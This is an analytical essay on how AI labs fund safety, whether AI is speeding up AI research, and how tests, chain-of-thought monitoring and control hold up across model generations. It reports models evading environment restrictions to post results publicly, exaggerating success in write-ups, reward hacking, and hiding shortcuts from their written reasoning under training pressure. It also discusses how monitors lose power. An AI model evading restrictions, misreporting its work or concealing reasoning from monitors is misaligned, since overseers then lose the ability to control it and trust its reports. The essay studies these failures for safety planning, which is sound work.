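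### The 20% that OpenAI promised in 2023

OpenAI had announced an alarming scenario once before, and reportedly did not spend accordingly. In July 2023 it said superintelligence could arrive within the decade. It formed a Superalignment team to solve, within four years, the main technical problems of controlling such a system, and promised the team 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured to date. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left and OpenAI dissolved the team. *Fortune*, citing people familiar with the work, reported that month that the team had never received anything close to the promised amount and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

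The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it applied only to computing power that OpenAI already had. Suppose a lab has 100 units a year when it promises 20% of them to safety, and its supply doubles annually. Over four years it has 100 + 200 + 400 + 800 = 1,500 units. Reserving 20 units each year for safety uses 80 of them, or about 5%.

This case is strong evidence that a stated scenario is not enough to change a lab's budget. OpenAI's language in 2023 was about as dramatic as Pachocki's three years later, and the difference in spending may be due to what the money was for. Superalignment was research for a future system, and OpenAI could keep training and selling models without it. After the Hugging Face breach, the company treated monitoring and containment as conditions for resuming its most valuable work. Safety spending is much better protected from competing uses of a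 lab's chips when the lab needs it to continue its work.

### Papers, grades and unpublished budgets

Outsiders can also check whether a lab's spending fits its stated scenario by looking at the research it publishes. In 2024, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy counted 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found little or nothing on safety problems that arise when multiple AI systems interact, on deliberately building misaligned models to study, or on designs meant to be safe from the start. In 2025, Ilan Strauss and colleagues examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five companies and six universities. They found that company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and pre-release testing, while problems that appear in use, such as bias, received less attention.

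This result is odd because the industry's best-known safety argument in 2025 was about learning from deployment. But a paper count misses nearly all of a lab's security work and most of what the lab learns from its users, which it may never publish. It also counts a theory paper that took two people a month the same as an experiment that used thousands of chips.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the race to build superintelligence, publishes an AI Safety Index, most recently in a Summer 2026 edition. In the Summer 2025 edition, Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company scored above a D for its plans to keep superhuman AI under control. The reviewers graded policies, practices and disclosures, so a lab could raise its grade by publishing a better plan without spending more to carry it out.

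Anthropic was criticized despite its high place in the ranking. Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) announced an open statement on 18 November whose signatories included the writer Steven Pinker, several Nobel laureates and two of the institute's founders. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, accused Anthropic of warning the public about recursive self-improvement while describing it to prospective investors as a competitive advantage. The institute also says that in 2026 Anthropic dropped earlier promises to pause unsafe development and, citing the company's share-offering documents, that Claude writes over 90% of its own code.

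The institute is hardly neutral, but the gap it describes is real. Anthropic's safety measures and its decision to hand more AI development to AI both fit a fast-continuous takeoff. The documents also contain a partial defence. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) that Anthropic told investors it didn't intend to let Claude design frontier models autonomously without effective human oversight. It was considering changing its safety policy to keep people in charge. It also admitted that it had failed to notice large accelerations in its own research as they happened, and might do so again.

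If a lab can miss a change of that size from the inside, outsiders will have more trouble. They know that Anthropic moved 150 engineers, but not what share of its safety and product staff this was or how many have gone back. They know OpenAI's monitoring cost only as a percentage of an undisclosed amount. Neither company publishes its total safety spending, so outsiders cannot tell whether new work on containment added to the safety budget or took chips and people from alignment research. A pause can also mislead them. In a blog post summarised by Fortune (2026), OpenAI wrote that experiments per researcher had reached their highest recorded level in mid-August, around the time it was describing its slowdown.

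### How to infer a lab's scenario from what it funds

With incomplete figures, one can still work backwards from what a lab does:

1. List what the lab has actually given up, such as chips, staff time, release dates and training runs. Leave out promises until there is evidence that it kept them.
2. Find out what each percentage is a percentage of. If the total is secret, try several plausible values and see whether the conclusion changes.
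3. Set aside anything that customers, existing law or a recent incident would have forced the lab to do anyway. A repaired test environment says little about takeoff.
4. For the remaining work, ask how soon it has to pay off and where it offers protection. Heavy spending on studying released models and helping outside institutions adapt suggests the gradual scenario. Automated safety research, checks during training and limits on using models to build their successors suggest the fast-continuous one. A lab that expected a sudden jump would put its money into theory, or stop building.
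5. Look at the capability budget too. If a lab pays for automated AI research while its safety plan assumes years of gradual adaptation, the two budgets imply different scenarios, and the larger one is probably the better guide to what its leaders expect.
6. Check again some months after the last incident. Spending that continues once the immediate fault is fixed is much better evidence of a belief about the future.

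## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

Anthropic's 14-day wait is useful only if its models can help build their successors faster. If each new model shortens the work on the next, labs have less time to carry out any safety plan than they would expect from past progress.

### The feedback loop and what slows it

Better AI helps researchers work faster, which in turn leads to better AI. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how much each generation of models adds to the speed of research. Suppose a lab needs 12 months to build a new generation. If each generation doubles the speed of research, the following ones take six months, three months and six weeks, and the lab could go through any number of generations in under two years. If AI instead doubles the speed once and adds little afterwards, every later generation takes about six months, and the lab stays at about twice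 its original speed.

A shortage of computing power can limit how much AI speeds up AI research, because researchers who think of ten times as many experiments still need chips to run them. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, discusses a rough formula proposed by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed-up in research is the speed-up in labour to the power 0.55, multiplied by the growth in compute to the power 0.45. Under this formula, ten times as much labour with the same chips would make research only about 3.5 times as fast.

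Amdahl's law also limits the loop as long as people do part of the work at their old pace. If AI makes 80% of the work in a 100-day project ten times as fast, that part takes eight days, the rest still takes 20, and the whole project goes about 3.6 times as fast (100/28). Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would go only five times as fast.

The two limits compound. If AI makes a lab's researchers 3.6 times as productive and the lab gets no new chips, Greenblatt's formula gives a research speed-up of 3.6^0.55, or about 2. The lab's research could therefore be only about twice as fast even if AI did most of the work at ten times human speed.

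### Anthropic's figures about its own staff

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May, up from a few percent before February 2025. Anthropic considers this figure conservative because its method misses some of Claude's code. It also reported that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

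Kwa estimated how much eight times as much code increases research output. Under standard economic assumptions about how coding and other work combine, if researchers used to spend half their time coding, their output rises √8-fold, or about 2.8 times. Kwa settles on about 2.5, partly because AI probably speeds up routine code more than important code. If AI also uses nearly twice as many lines for the same job, the figure falls to around 2. Under Greenblatt's formula, even a 2.8-fold increase would make overall research only about 1.8 times as fast. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the assumptions.

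Anthropic also polled 130 research staff in March. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, because people may not have considered the question carefully. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks the company to say exactly what the question was and how long people spent answering it. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already given little weight to an earlier staff survey, citing its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers.

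There is good reason to distrust such answers. In METR's trial with early-2025 tools, open-source developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but thought it had made them about 20% faster. In a later trial, METR (2026) estimated that returning developers took 18% less time with AI (with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and that new recruits took 4% less. The real gain could be much larger, because the developers and tasks that dropped out of the experiment may have been those that AI helped most. The developers in both trials didn't work at a frontier lab and had weaker models than Anthropic's staff now have, so the trials are better evidence of how reliable self-reports are than of how much AI speeds up work at Anthropic.

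Anthropic tested models' research judgement on 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April.

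But Anthropic chose these moments because the researcher had done badly. In 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The 64% therefore doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative, because both models faced the same cases.

Claude does far better when someone else sets the goal. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. The average speed-up rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic warns that these gains depend on how inefficient the starting code is, so a real training run wouldn't become 52 times as fast.

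### METR's estimate that progress has doubled

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how quickly Anthropic's models are improving, whereas lines of code and surveys measure what goes into the research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

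METR's main measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained on this index 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR includes other developers' models, the figure drops to 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

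Faster progress could have causes other than AI. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suspects that Mythos Preview owed its strength to an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic couldn't sustain. METR, which had access to the internal figures, is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. A change in method is another possible cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

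METR accepts that factors other than AI probably mattered in late 2025, but guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If this means 80% of the extra speed, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. That is close to the figure of 1.8 derived from Kwa's work on code output, though both numbers depend on guesses and the match may be a coincidence.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, stresses METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is probably the most important finding for anyone planning safety work, but Anthropic withheld the details about bottlenecks. Bot Mutiny adds that Anthropic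 dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. That check might have settled one of the main unknowns about its safety budget.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that the company reaches when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. The difference between 1.9 and 2 times as fast therefore matters more than it should. In August, Anthropic said in a public document that AI had not yet sped up its research by that much. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the document, and that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of its indicators.

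METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks Anthropic has now passed the threshold for dramatic acceleration, while the company told investors only that it "may imminently meet" it. Reasonable analyses put the speedup anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, so a lab can't tell from them whether it is just above or just below 2, and it will probably act late if it waits for proof.

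### Choosing experiments and inventing methods

A model that chooses experiments well needs fewer of them, which could partly make up for scarce compute. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) is a benchmark that measures this skill separately from coding. The model under test designs experiments, a fixed coding agent writes and runs them, and the model interprets the results. Each of the eight tasks allows 40 hours on a single chip. *TasteVal* compared 20 models with 24 human experts, at least two per task, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

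Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it typically needed less than half as much computing time to reach the same score. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, against $9,123 for an expert.

The quality of the final result hasn't accelerated in the same way. Judged only by final score, regardless of compute used, the best models have doubled their performance about every 14.6 months throughout, with no significant change in December. Recent models help more by reaching an expert's result sooner than by improving on it.

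Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas by using a model to label 540 final submissions. They found none with a major component that was missing from the existing literature. Most of the better runs combined known techniques. None of the human submissions contained such an invention either. Of those, 72% combined known techniques, 20% tuned an existing recipe and 8% modified a component. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent much, so this result doesn't show that people are better at inventing.

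The experts were better at judging results. The strongest ones first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. The tasks also come with a clear score, which frontier research seldom has. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant.

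Epoch AI tested invention more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). Its researchers asked two models to find a training method as good as one that people had recently developed, which neither model had seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol had achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 had achieved 2%. Both models exaggerated their success in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but still didn't match the human method, and their results are hard to interpret because they already knew about it.

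Kirgis and colleagues reached a similar result in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents two research questions whose answers nobody had published. The agents handled all the engineering, but the researchers behind the original projects rejected the findings of both resulting papers.

These two tests cover three problems in total, and labs have released stronger models since. But the results are consistent with what METR heard inside Anthropic, that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although researchers reported "signs of life". Amodei said on 30 November that models can't yet build their successors without people but may be able to soon, according to The Straits Times.

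Anthropic argues that breakthroughs such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart, and that most progress between them comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If that is right, AI that is weak at invention can still speed up a lab's research, but only up to a limit. In the earlier example, where people still do a fifth of the work at their old pace, the lab can go up to five times as fast.

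Researchers will find it increasingly difficult to use public tests to settle whether AI is already speeding up AI research. Testing whether a model can reinvent a method that people developed works only until that method appears in the model's training data. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

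### What forecasters conclude

In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts much earlier. All the update's forecasters now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a great deal. Previously, the earliest date by which any of them gave this even odds was 2029. They now see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

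When Jaffe and Sherburn fed their results into the same group's forecasting model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, and the probability that better research taste alone would set off a self-sustaining acceleration rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that models improve as quickly at research on a frontier lab's clusters as they do on one chip.

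Cotra goes further with another naive extrapolation, in which superintelligence arrives within a year if the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, similarly thinks full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. Cotra and Mowshowitz both start from METR's report, and the AI Futures Project also relies mainly on an estimate of how much AI is speeding up one lab. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because an error in that estimate would affect all three.

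The researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published in November. The gap between 2027 and 2040 exaggerates the disagreement, because the earlier date is for replacing AI researchers, a much smaller achievement than automating everything. Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Even a lab that relied only on Erdil's estimates would have reason to prepare for a fast takeoff within about two years.

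### Which scenario the evidence fits

METR's estimate and the three-month doubling in how efficiently models choose experiments best fit the fast-continuous scenario. Both are changes in the slope of a trend, with no large leap from one model to the next. The steady growth in final scores on *TasteVal* and the failed attempts at invention fit the gradual scenario better. A speed-up that came mostly from reasoning models and faster coding would also fit the gradual scenario better, if labs have already gotten most of those gains.

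These results don't point to a sudden jump, but they are poor evidence against one because they all concern language models that people are improving step by step. If someone discovered a fundamentally different and much more powerful method, as in the scenario *Foom & Doom 1* describes, there would be no sign of it in the earlier data.

To tell the gradual scenario from the fast-continuous one, a lab would have to measure whether the speed-up keeps growing after adjusting for growth in compute. Suppose AI has doubled the rate of progress this year. If the rate stays there, the next two years will bring four years' worth of progress at the old pace. If it doubles again each year, they will bring twelve years' worth (4 + 8).

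METR's method could probably detect the difference, but slowly. If the rate rose from 1.9 to 3.8 times the old pace and the uncertainty grew in proportion, the new interval would be about 3.0 to 5.6, which doesn't overlap with the present 1.5 to 2.8. But METR's estimate used about a year of data. If it needed another year of data at the higher rate, AI would make as much progress before the result was in as it would have made in almost four years at the old pace.

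The share of research that AI performs is easier to track than the rate of progress, but less useful. Sarma and colleagues regard the automation of AI research as the most relevant early sign of rapid gains, and suggest that planners revise their longer timelines if AI substantially automates more than 50% of it. By Amdahl's law, a lab that automates half its work can at most double its speed, while one that automates 95% can speed up by at most twentyfold. Most of the danger to a safety plan arises as the share rises from 50% to 95%, so planners would do better to watch the rate of progress as well.

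Sarma and colleagues want labs to develop standard ways of tracking internally whether AI is speeding up their research, because outsiders can only infer this from indirect signs. Anthropic allowed METR to publish the overall rate, but not its estimates of algorithmic progress, which outsiders would need to separate the effect of better research from that of more chips.

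## Whether lessons from today's models carry over to stronger ones

The less time a lab has with each model, the more it depends on what it learned from earlier ones. Both the gradual and the fast-continuous plans need safety findings from one model to hold for the next, but on the sudden-jump view they won't hold when it matters. Labs already rely on findings carrying over in formal documents. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) uses Claude Opus 4's continuity with earlier models as evidence that it couldn't scheme (secretly pursue aims of its own) or write its reasoning in a coded form.

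### Failures, tests and remedies

A failure carries over if a stronger model still goes wrong in the same way. A test carries over if it would still detect that failure in the stronger model, and a remedy does if it still prevents the failure or limits the damage.

A lab often can't tell from test scores which of these has happened. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so attacks succeeded about one eighteenth as often. OpenAI also retired two older sets of prompt-injection tests because recent models pass nearly all of them. A near-perfect score may mean that the remedy works or that the test no longer finds the failure. To help distinguish these possibilities, OpenAI took half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests, which use prompts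 designed to get past a model's refusals, from an attacker model it hadn't used to produce training data.

When a test stops working, the lab sees good results whether or not the model is safe. This is usually worse than having a remedy stop working, because a good test would reveal that failure and the lab could try something else.

Safety fixes often fail to carry over to newer models. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios, in which an agent can break a rule to reach its target. Violations became less common in five families and more common in four, rising by 14.9 percentage points for GPT and 22.8 for Grok. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) also found mixed results across eight releases. Attacks succeeded more often against the newer GPT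 and Claude models and less often against the newer Pixtral and Qwen models. A developer evidently can't assume that an upgrade will be as safe as the old model. But the same tests still worked well enough on newer models to reveal the regressions, probably because a broken rule or a harmful answer is fairly easy to recognise.

### OpenAI's long-running model

In July 2026, OpenAI described its staff's early use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved a famous conjecture in geometry, but its persistence also made it harder to contain. It often kept trying when it met a restriction, whereas earlier models generally stopped and returned to the user. Once, after being told to share results only on an internal channel, it spent an hour getting past the restrictions on its environment and then posted the results publicly. In another case, each step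 could pass as acceptable, but nobody would have approved the combined result.

OpenAI's existing tests had missed these failures. The company noticed them because it had allowed only limited use of the model and was monitoring that use. It paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also built a monitor that follows a whole task and can pause it. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. Several weeks after restoring limited access, it had seen no serious circumvention.

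One can fairly read this as a success for iteration. The failures appeared while few people had access, and OpenAI used them to improve both the model and its safeguards. Models that did better on the tests built from real incidents also behaved more safely in use. OpenAI later followed much the same procedure with Astra, which had to pass alignment tests before any internal use and then went through a period of restricted access. OpenAI based the monitoring it provides for Astra's outside users on its internal system.

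The same events also show that the earlier tests didn't carry over. OpenAI had designed them for shorter tasks, and a model that could work for longer failed in ways they didn't cover. Greater persistence was enough to make the tests inadequate, without a leap in general intelligence. The replay can't show that the new safeguards will work on the next model, because OpenAI ran it on the same model. The evidence is limited even for that model, because OpenAI gives no catch rate and couldn't reconstruct the old situations perfectly or make the model misbehave in the same way each time.

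Both readings are right, because the way of working carried over but the tests didn't. A lab can start with a few users, watch closely and stop when something goes wrong, even if its tests are incomplete. This works as long as the lab notices each new kind of failure and survives the first example of it, and MIRI expects that to stop being true. It also takes time, and OpenAI doesn't say how long access stayed paused. A fast-continuous plan depends on that number, because a two-month repair is tolerable if the next model is six months away but not if it is two weeks away.

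### The decline of chain-of-thought monitoring

A lab would need fewer of these repairs if it could predict how a model will apply its training to new situations. Pachocki writes that OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of this and probably won't have one soon without help from more powerful AI. Rewarding good behaviour during training works well on average, but its success depends on how many kinds of situation the training covers. During the Hugging Face breach, for example, the agents refrained from manipulating people but crossed other boundaries that their training should also have taught them to respect. Developers can instead instil good behaviour through the text a model first learns from, but later training on very hard goals may distort that behaviour. Pachocki therefore thinks that checking whether alignment has worked is arguably more important for now than the methods for achieving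 it.

OpenAI hoped to do this checking mainly through chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Modern models owe much of their ability to this reasoning. If developers reward only the result, the model has no direct incentive to hide bad aims in its reasoning. The reasoning also becomes more useful to a monitor as the model relies on it for harder work, so the method seemed likely to scale. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) showed that the weaker GPT-4o could monitor o3-mini, a reasoning model, for reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. Reading the reasoning could be far more effective than watching only actions and answers. OpenAI had already hidden the reasoning of its first such model, o1-preview, from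 users, mainly to avoid pressure to train the reasoning to be more presentable.

Researchers knew that monitoring a model's written reasoning might not remain effective. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, recommended the method but warned that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed. *Monitoring monitorability*, an OpenAI paper, listed several reasons to expect monitorability to decline, including that training might accidentally put pressure on the reasoning and that larger models have less need to write it down. The evidence at the end of 2025 was still encouraging. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that reinforcement learning at the scale of the time did not materially harm monitorability, though it examined only two frontier training runs and warned that much larger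 ones might be different.

Nine months later, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on the method was steadily diminishing, for three reasons:

- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, so it is harder to leave the reasoning alone.
- Models are getting better at thinking about their own reasoning and controlling it.
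- Models can do much more without writing any reasoning down.

OpenAI has measured models' growing control over their reasoning by asking them to shape it in particular ways. *Astra is hard to monitor*, an essay on the system card, quotes success rates of 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for Astra on reasoning of similar length. The essay argues that Astra became harder to monitor by more than its general ability would predict, so something else must have changed too. These three figures don't settle whether that is right, because Astra's improvement was no larger than the one before it. The odds of success (successes divided by failures) rose about elevenfold from GPT-5.5 Thinking to GPT-5.6 Sol and about eightfold from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra. But another eightfold rise would take the success rate to about 93%.

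General ability can't be the only cause, because companies' models differ in ways it doesn't explain. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over its reasoning than any model current in October. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because the benchmark that measures such control didn't exist yet. A weakness that seems new in one model may therefore have been present in an older model that nobody tested for it.

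A weaker monitor also makes it harder to tell whether a remedy has worked. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as better aligned than Sol and harder to monitor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. Suppose Sol had misbehaved 100 times and the monitor had caught 90 of those cases. If the monitor also caught 90% of Astra's cases, 45 flags would mean Astra had misbehaved 50 times. If it caught only 45% of them, 45 flags would mean Astra had misbehaved 100 times, as many as Sol.

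OpenAI's monitors probably haven't become much worse. They have access to a model's actions as well as its chain of thought, and *Astra is hard to monitor* notes that monitors restricted to actions reportedly work better on Astra than they did before. OpenAI got its most worrying results by instructing the model to evade monitoring, and it found no evidence that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text. OpenAI's tests of behaviour also improved. Chain-of-thought monitoring has become weaker but is still useful.

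A safety budget has to account for how long the method will stay useful. In December 2025, Shah's median estimate was another four years. *Astra is hard to monitor* says that if models' growing ability alone explains the decline, the method probably won't last another year unless someone improves it. A lab can't yet tell which estimate is right, but it would be reckless to wait until the method fails before paying for a replacement.

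### Google's accidental penalty

A lab can also damage a test by trying to fix the failure. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng quotes the details from Google's safety report. The run was small, and Google didn't use it for any production model.

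During training, the model's mentions of shortcuts in its reasoning fell by 61%, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number unmentioned rose about fourfold, from 11 to 46. A lab that looked only at the reasoning would have concluded that the penalty was working.

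In a comparable run where the penalty didn't apply to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, but two small runs can't show how large the effect would be in a frontier model.

Baker and colleagues had warned of this a year and a half earlier. *The Most Forbidden Technique*, a commentary on their paper, turned the warning into a rule that developers should never train on the evidence they use to detect misbehaviour, because the model will learn to hide the misbehaviour. The finding therefore carried over from one company's models to another's, which counts against the idea that experiments on today's models teach nothing about later ones. But the warning didn't prevent the accident. The commentary had also warned that the rule is harder to follow than it looks, and *Astra is hard to monitor* suggests that Anthropic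 may have broken it by accident too. A lab that runs more training with less human attention needs an automatic check that no reward or penalty depends on the reasoning, and the expense should be small compared with the harm of losing the monitor.

### What has carried over, and how far

Knowledge of how models fail has carried over best to newer models. Researchers caught o3-mini exploiting flawed scoring in early 2025, and Google was still studying the same behaviour in late 2026. OpenAI's researchers also foresaw some of the ways chain-of-thought monitoring would weaken, though not how soon. Remedies have carried over less reliably, and developers have had to rebuild or extend them for new models.

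How long a test stays useful seems to depend on what it assumes about the model. Tests that check what a model did have held up fairly well. A test is less durable if it relies on the model being unable to do something, because the next model may be able to do it. For example, OpenAI's older tests were adequate for models that gave up when blocked, and chain-of-thought monitoring works best on models that need to write down their reasoning and can't control it well.

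These cases span at most about 18 months, from the work on o3-mini to Astra. If effective computing power kept growing elevenfold a year, the rate implied by the trends that Shah and colleagues cite, it grew about 36-fold in that time. That is a large increase for a product, but people could still judge most of what the models did at both the start and end of the period. Paul Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen, thinks that better grading and fixes for reward hacking will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

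Losing even a small share of tests with each generation becomes serious if generations are short. If 90% of the tests that work on one model still work on the next, only about 35% of a lab's original tests would work after ten generations (0.9^10). The lab would have five years to replace the rest at two generations a year, but only 140 days at one generation every 14 days, the fastest pace that Anthropic's waiting period allows.

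### A trial across several generations

Nobody knows what share of safety lessons from today's models will carry over to stronger ones, but labs could measure it with a design like the one in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026). The paper collects attacks that work on one of four generations of Google's Gemma models and replays them on all the others. If old attacks still succeed on newer models, the fixes were superficial, and if new attacks also succeed on older models, the weakness already existed in those models.

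The study used three runs per model. With so few runs, a standard two-sided permutation test comparing any two models cannot give a p-value below 0.10. With four runs each, there would be 70 ways to divide the eight results between the two models, and the smallest possible p-value would be 2/70, or about 0.03.

A lab could extend the design to tests and remedies. It would freeze its monitors and safeguards as they stood for each generation, then apply them unchanged to every later one. Some of the cases should contain misbehaviour that the researchers planted or requested, because otherwise a missed failure would look like good behaviour. The lab would also need cases that newer models hadn't met in training. The views predict different results:

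| View | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual | Frozen tests lose a little power with each generation, and most new failures also appear in milder form in older models | Frozen tests lose most of their power within a generation or two |
| Fast-continuous | Tests weaken slowly per generation, and the lab repairs them before the next model arrives | Repairs take longer than the interval between models, even with AI's help |
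| Sudden jump | Unrelated tests work for several generations, then fail together after a small gain in capability | Safeguards frozen several generations ago still work on far stronger models |

Steady results would favour the first two views but couldn't rule out a sudden jump, because tests might keep working until just before it. A lab could approximate such a jump by having a team with access only to two-year-old models develop safeguards, then applying them once to its strongest model. MIRI's point about the first critical try would still stand even if the safeguards worked. But if they failed, the lab would have little reason to trust today's safeguards with a model that arrived after two years' progress in two months.

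## Control, interpretability and AI-run safety research under each scenario

When safeguards become ineffective faster than people can replace them, a lab can restrict its models more tightly (control), look for problems inside them (interpretability), or use AI to develop new safeguards (AI-run safety research). These approaches need very different amounts of time, so one that helps in one scenario may come too late in another.

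### Control and the window it is meant for

Control is meant to work even if a model deliberately tries to get around it. Its proponents, including Buck Shlegeris, intend it for the first AI systems able to transform research, which they expect to be roughly as capable as people. Control relies on people, and on weaker models that people already trust, to oversee a stronger model, so its proponents don't expect it to work once the stronger model is far more capable than its overseers.

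Before that window opens, a lab can make the simpler argument that its models couldn't cause severe harm even if they tried. In 2025, Shah and colleagues thought developers could still argue this, but that the argument might soon stop applying. It may already have stopped applying to hacking, given what OpenAI feared about Astra in August. Once this argument fails, a lab has to argue that it would notice harmful behaviour and step in before any damage was done, even if the AI systems doing the monitoring are also misaligned and choose not to report what they see.

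Labs can put control in place fairly quickly. Its proponents think it needs no fundamental breakthrough, and much of it resembles ordinary computer security. OpenAI extended its monitoring to many more training runs within weeks of the Hugging Face breach, far less time than a new theory of alignment would take.

The benefit of control depends on how long it works and what the lab does in that time. Suppose a lab uses AI it doesn't fully trust to do safety research five times as fast. If control works for three years, the lab gets 15 years' worth of research at the old pace, compared with 15 months' worth if it works for three months. But if the lab uses those three months only to build a stronger model, it ends up with a model that its controls can't contain and no new way to make it safe.

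Some critics expect labs to do just that. A method for getting useful work out of untrusted AI helps capability researchers as well as safety researchers, so capabilities could stay as far ahead of safety as before, or get further ahead. Shlegeris replies that this objection applies to almost anything that gives developers more options, and that control was never meant to be a complete plan. He and his colleagues also tell labs to be very wary of building AI far beyond human level. Their case for control is therefore much stronger if a lab has decided beforehand how much of the AI's work will go to safety.

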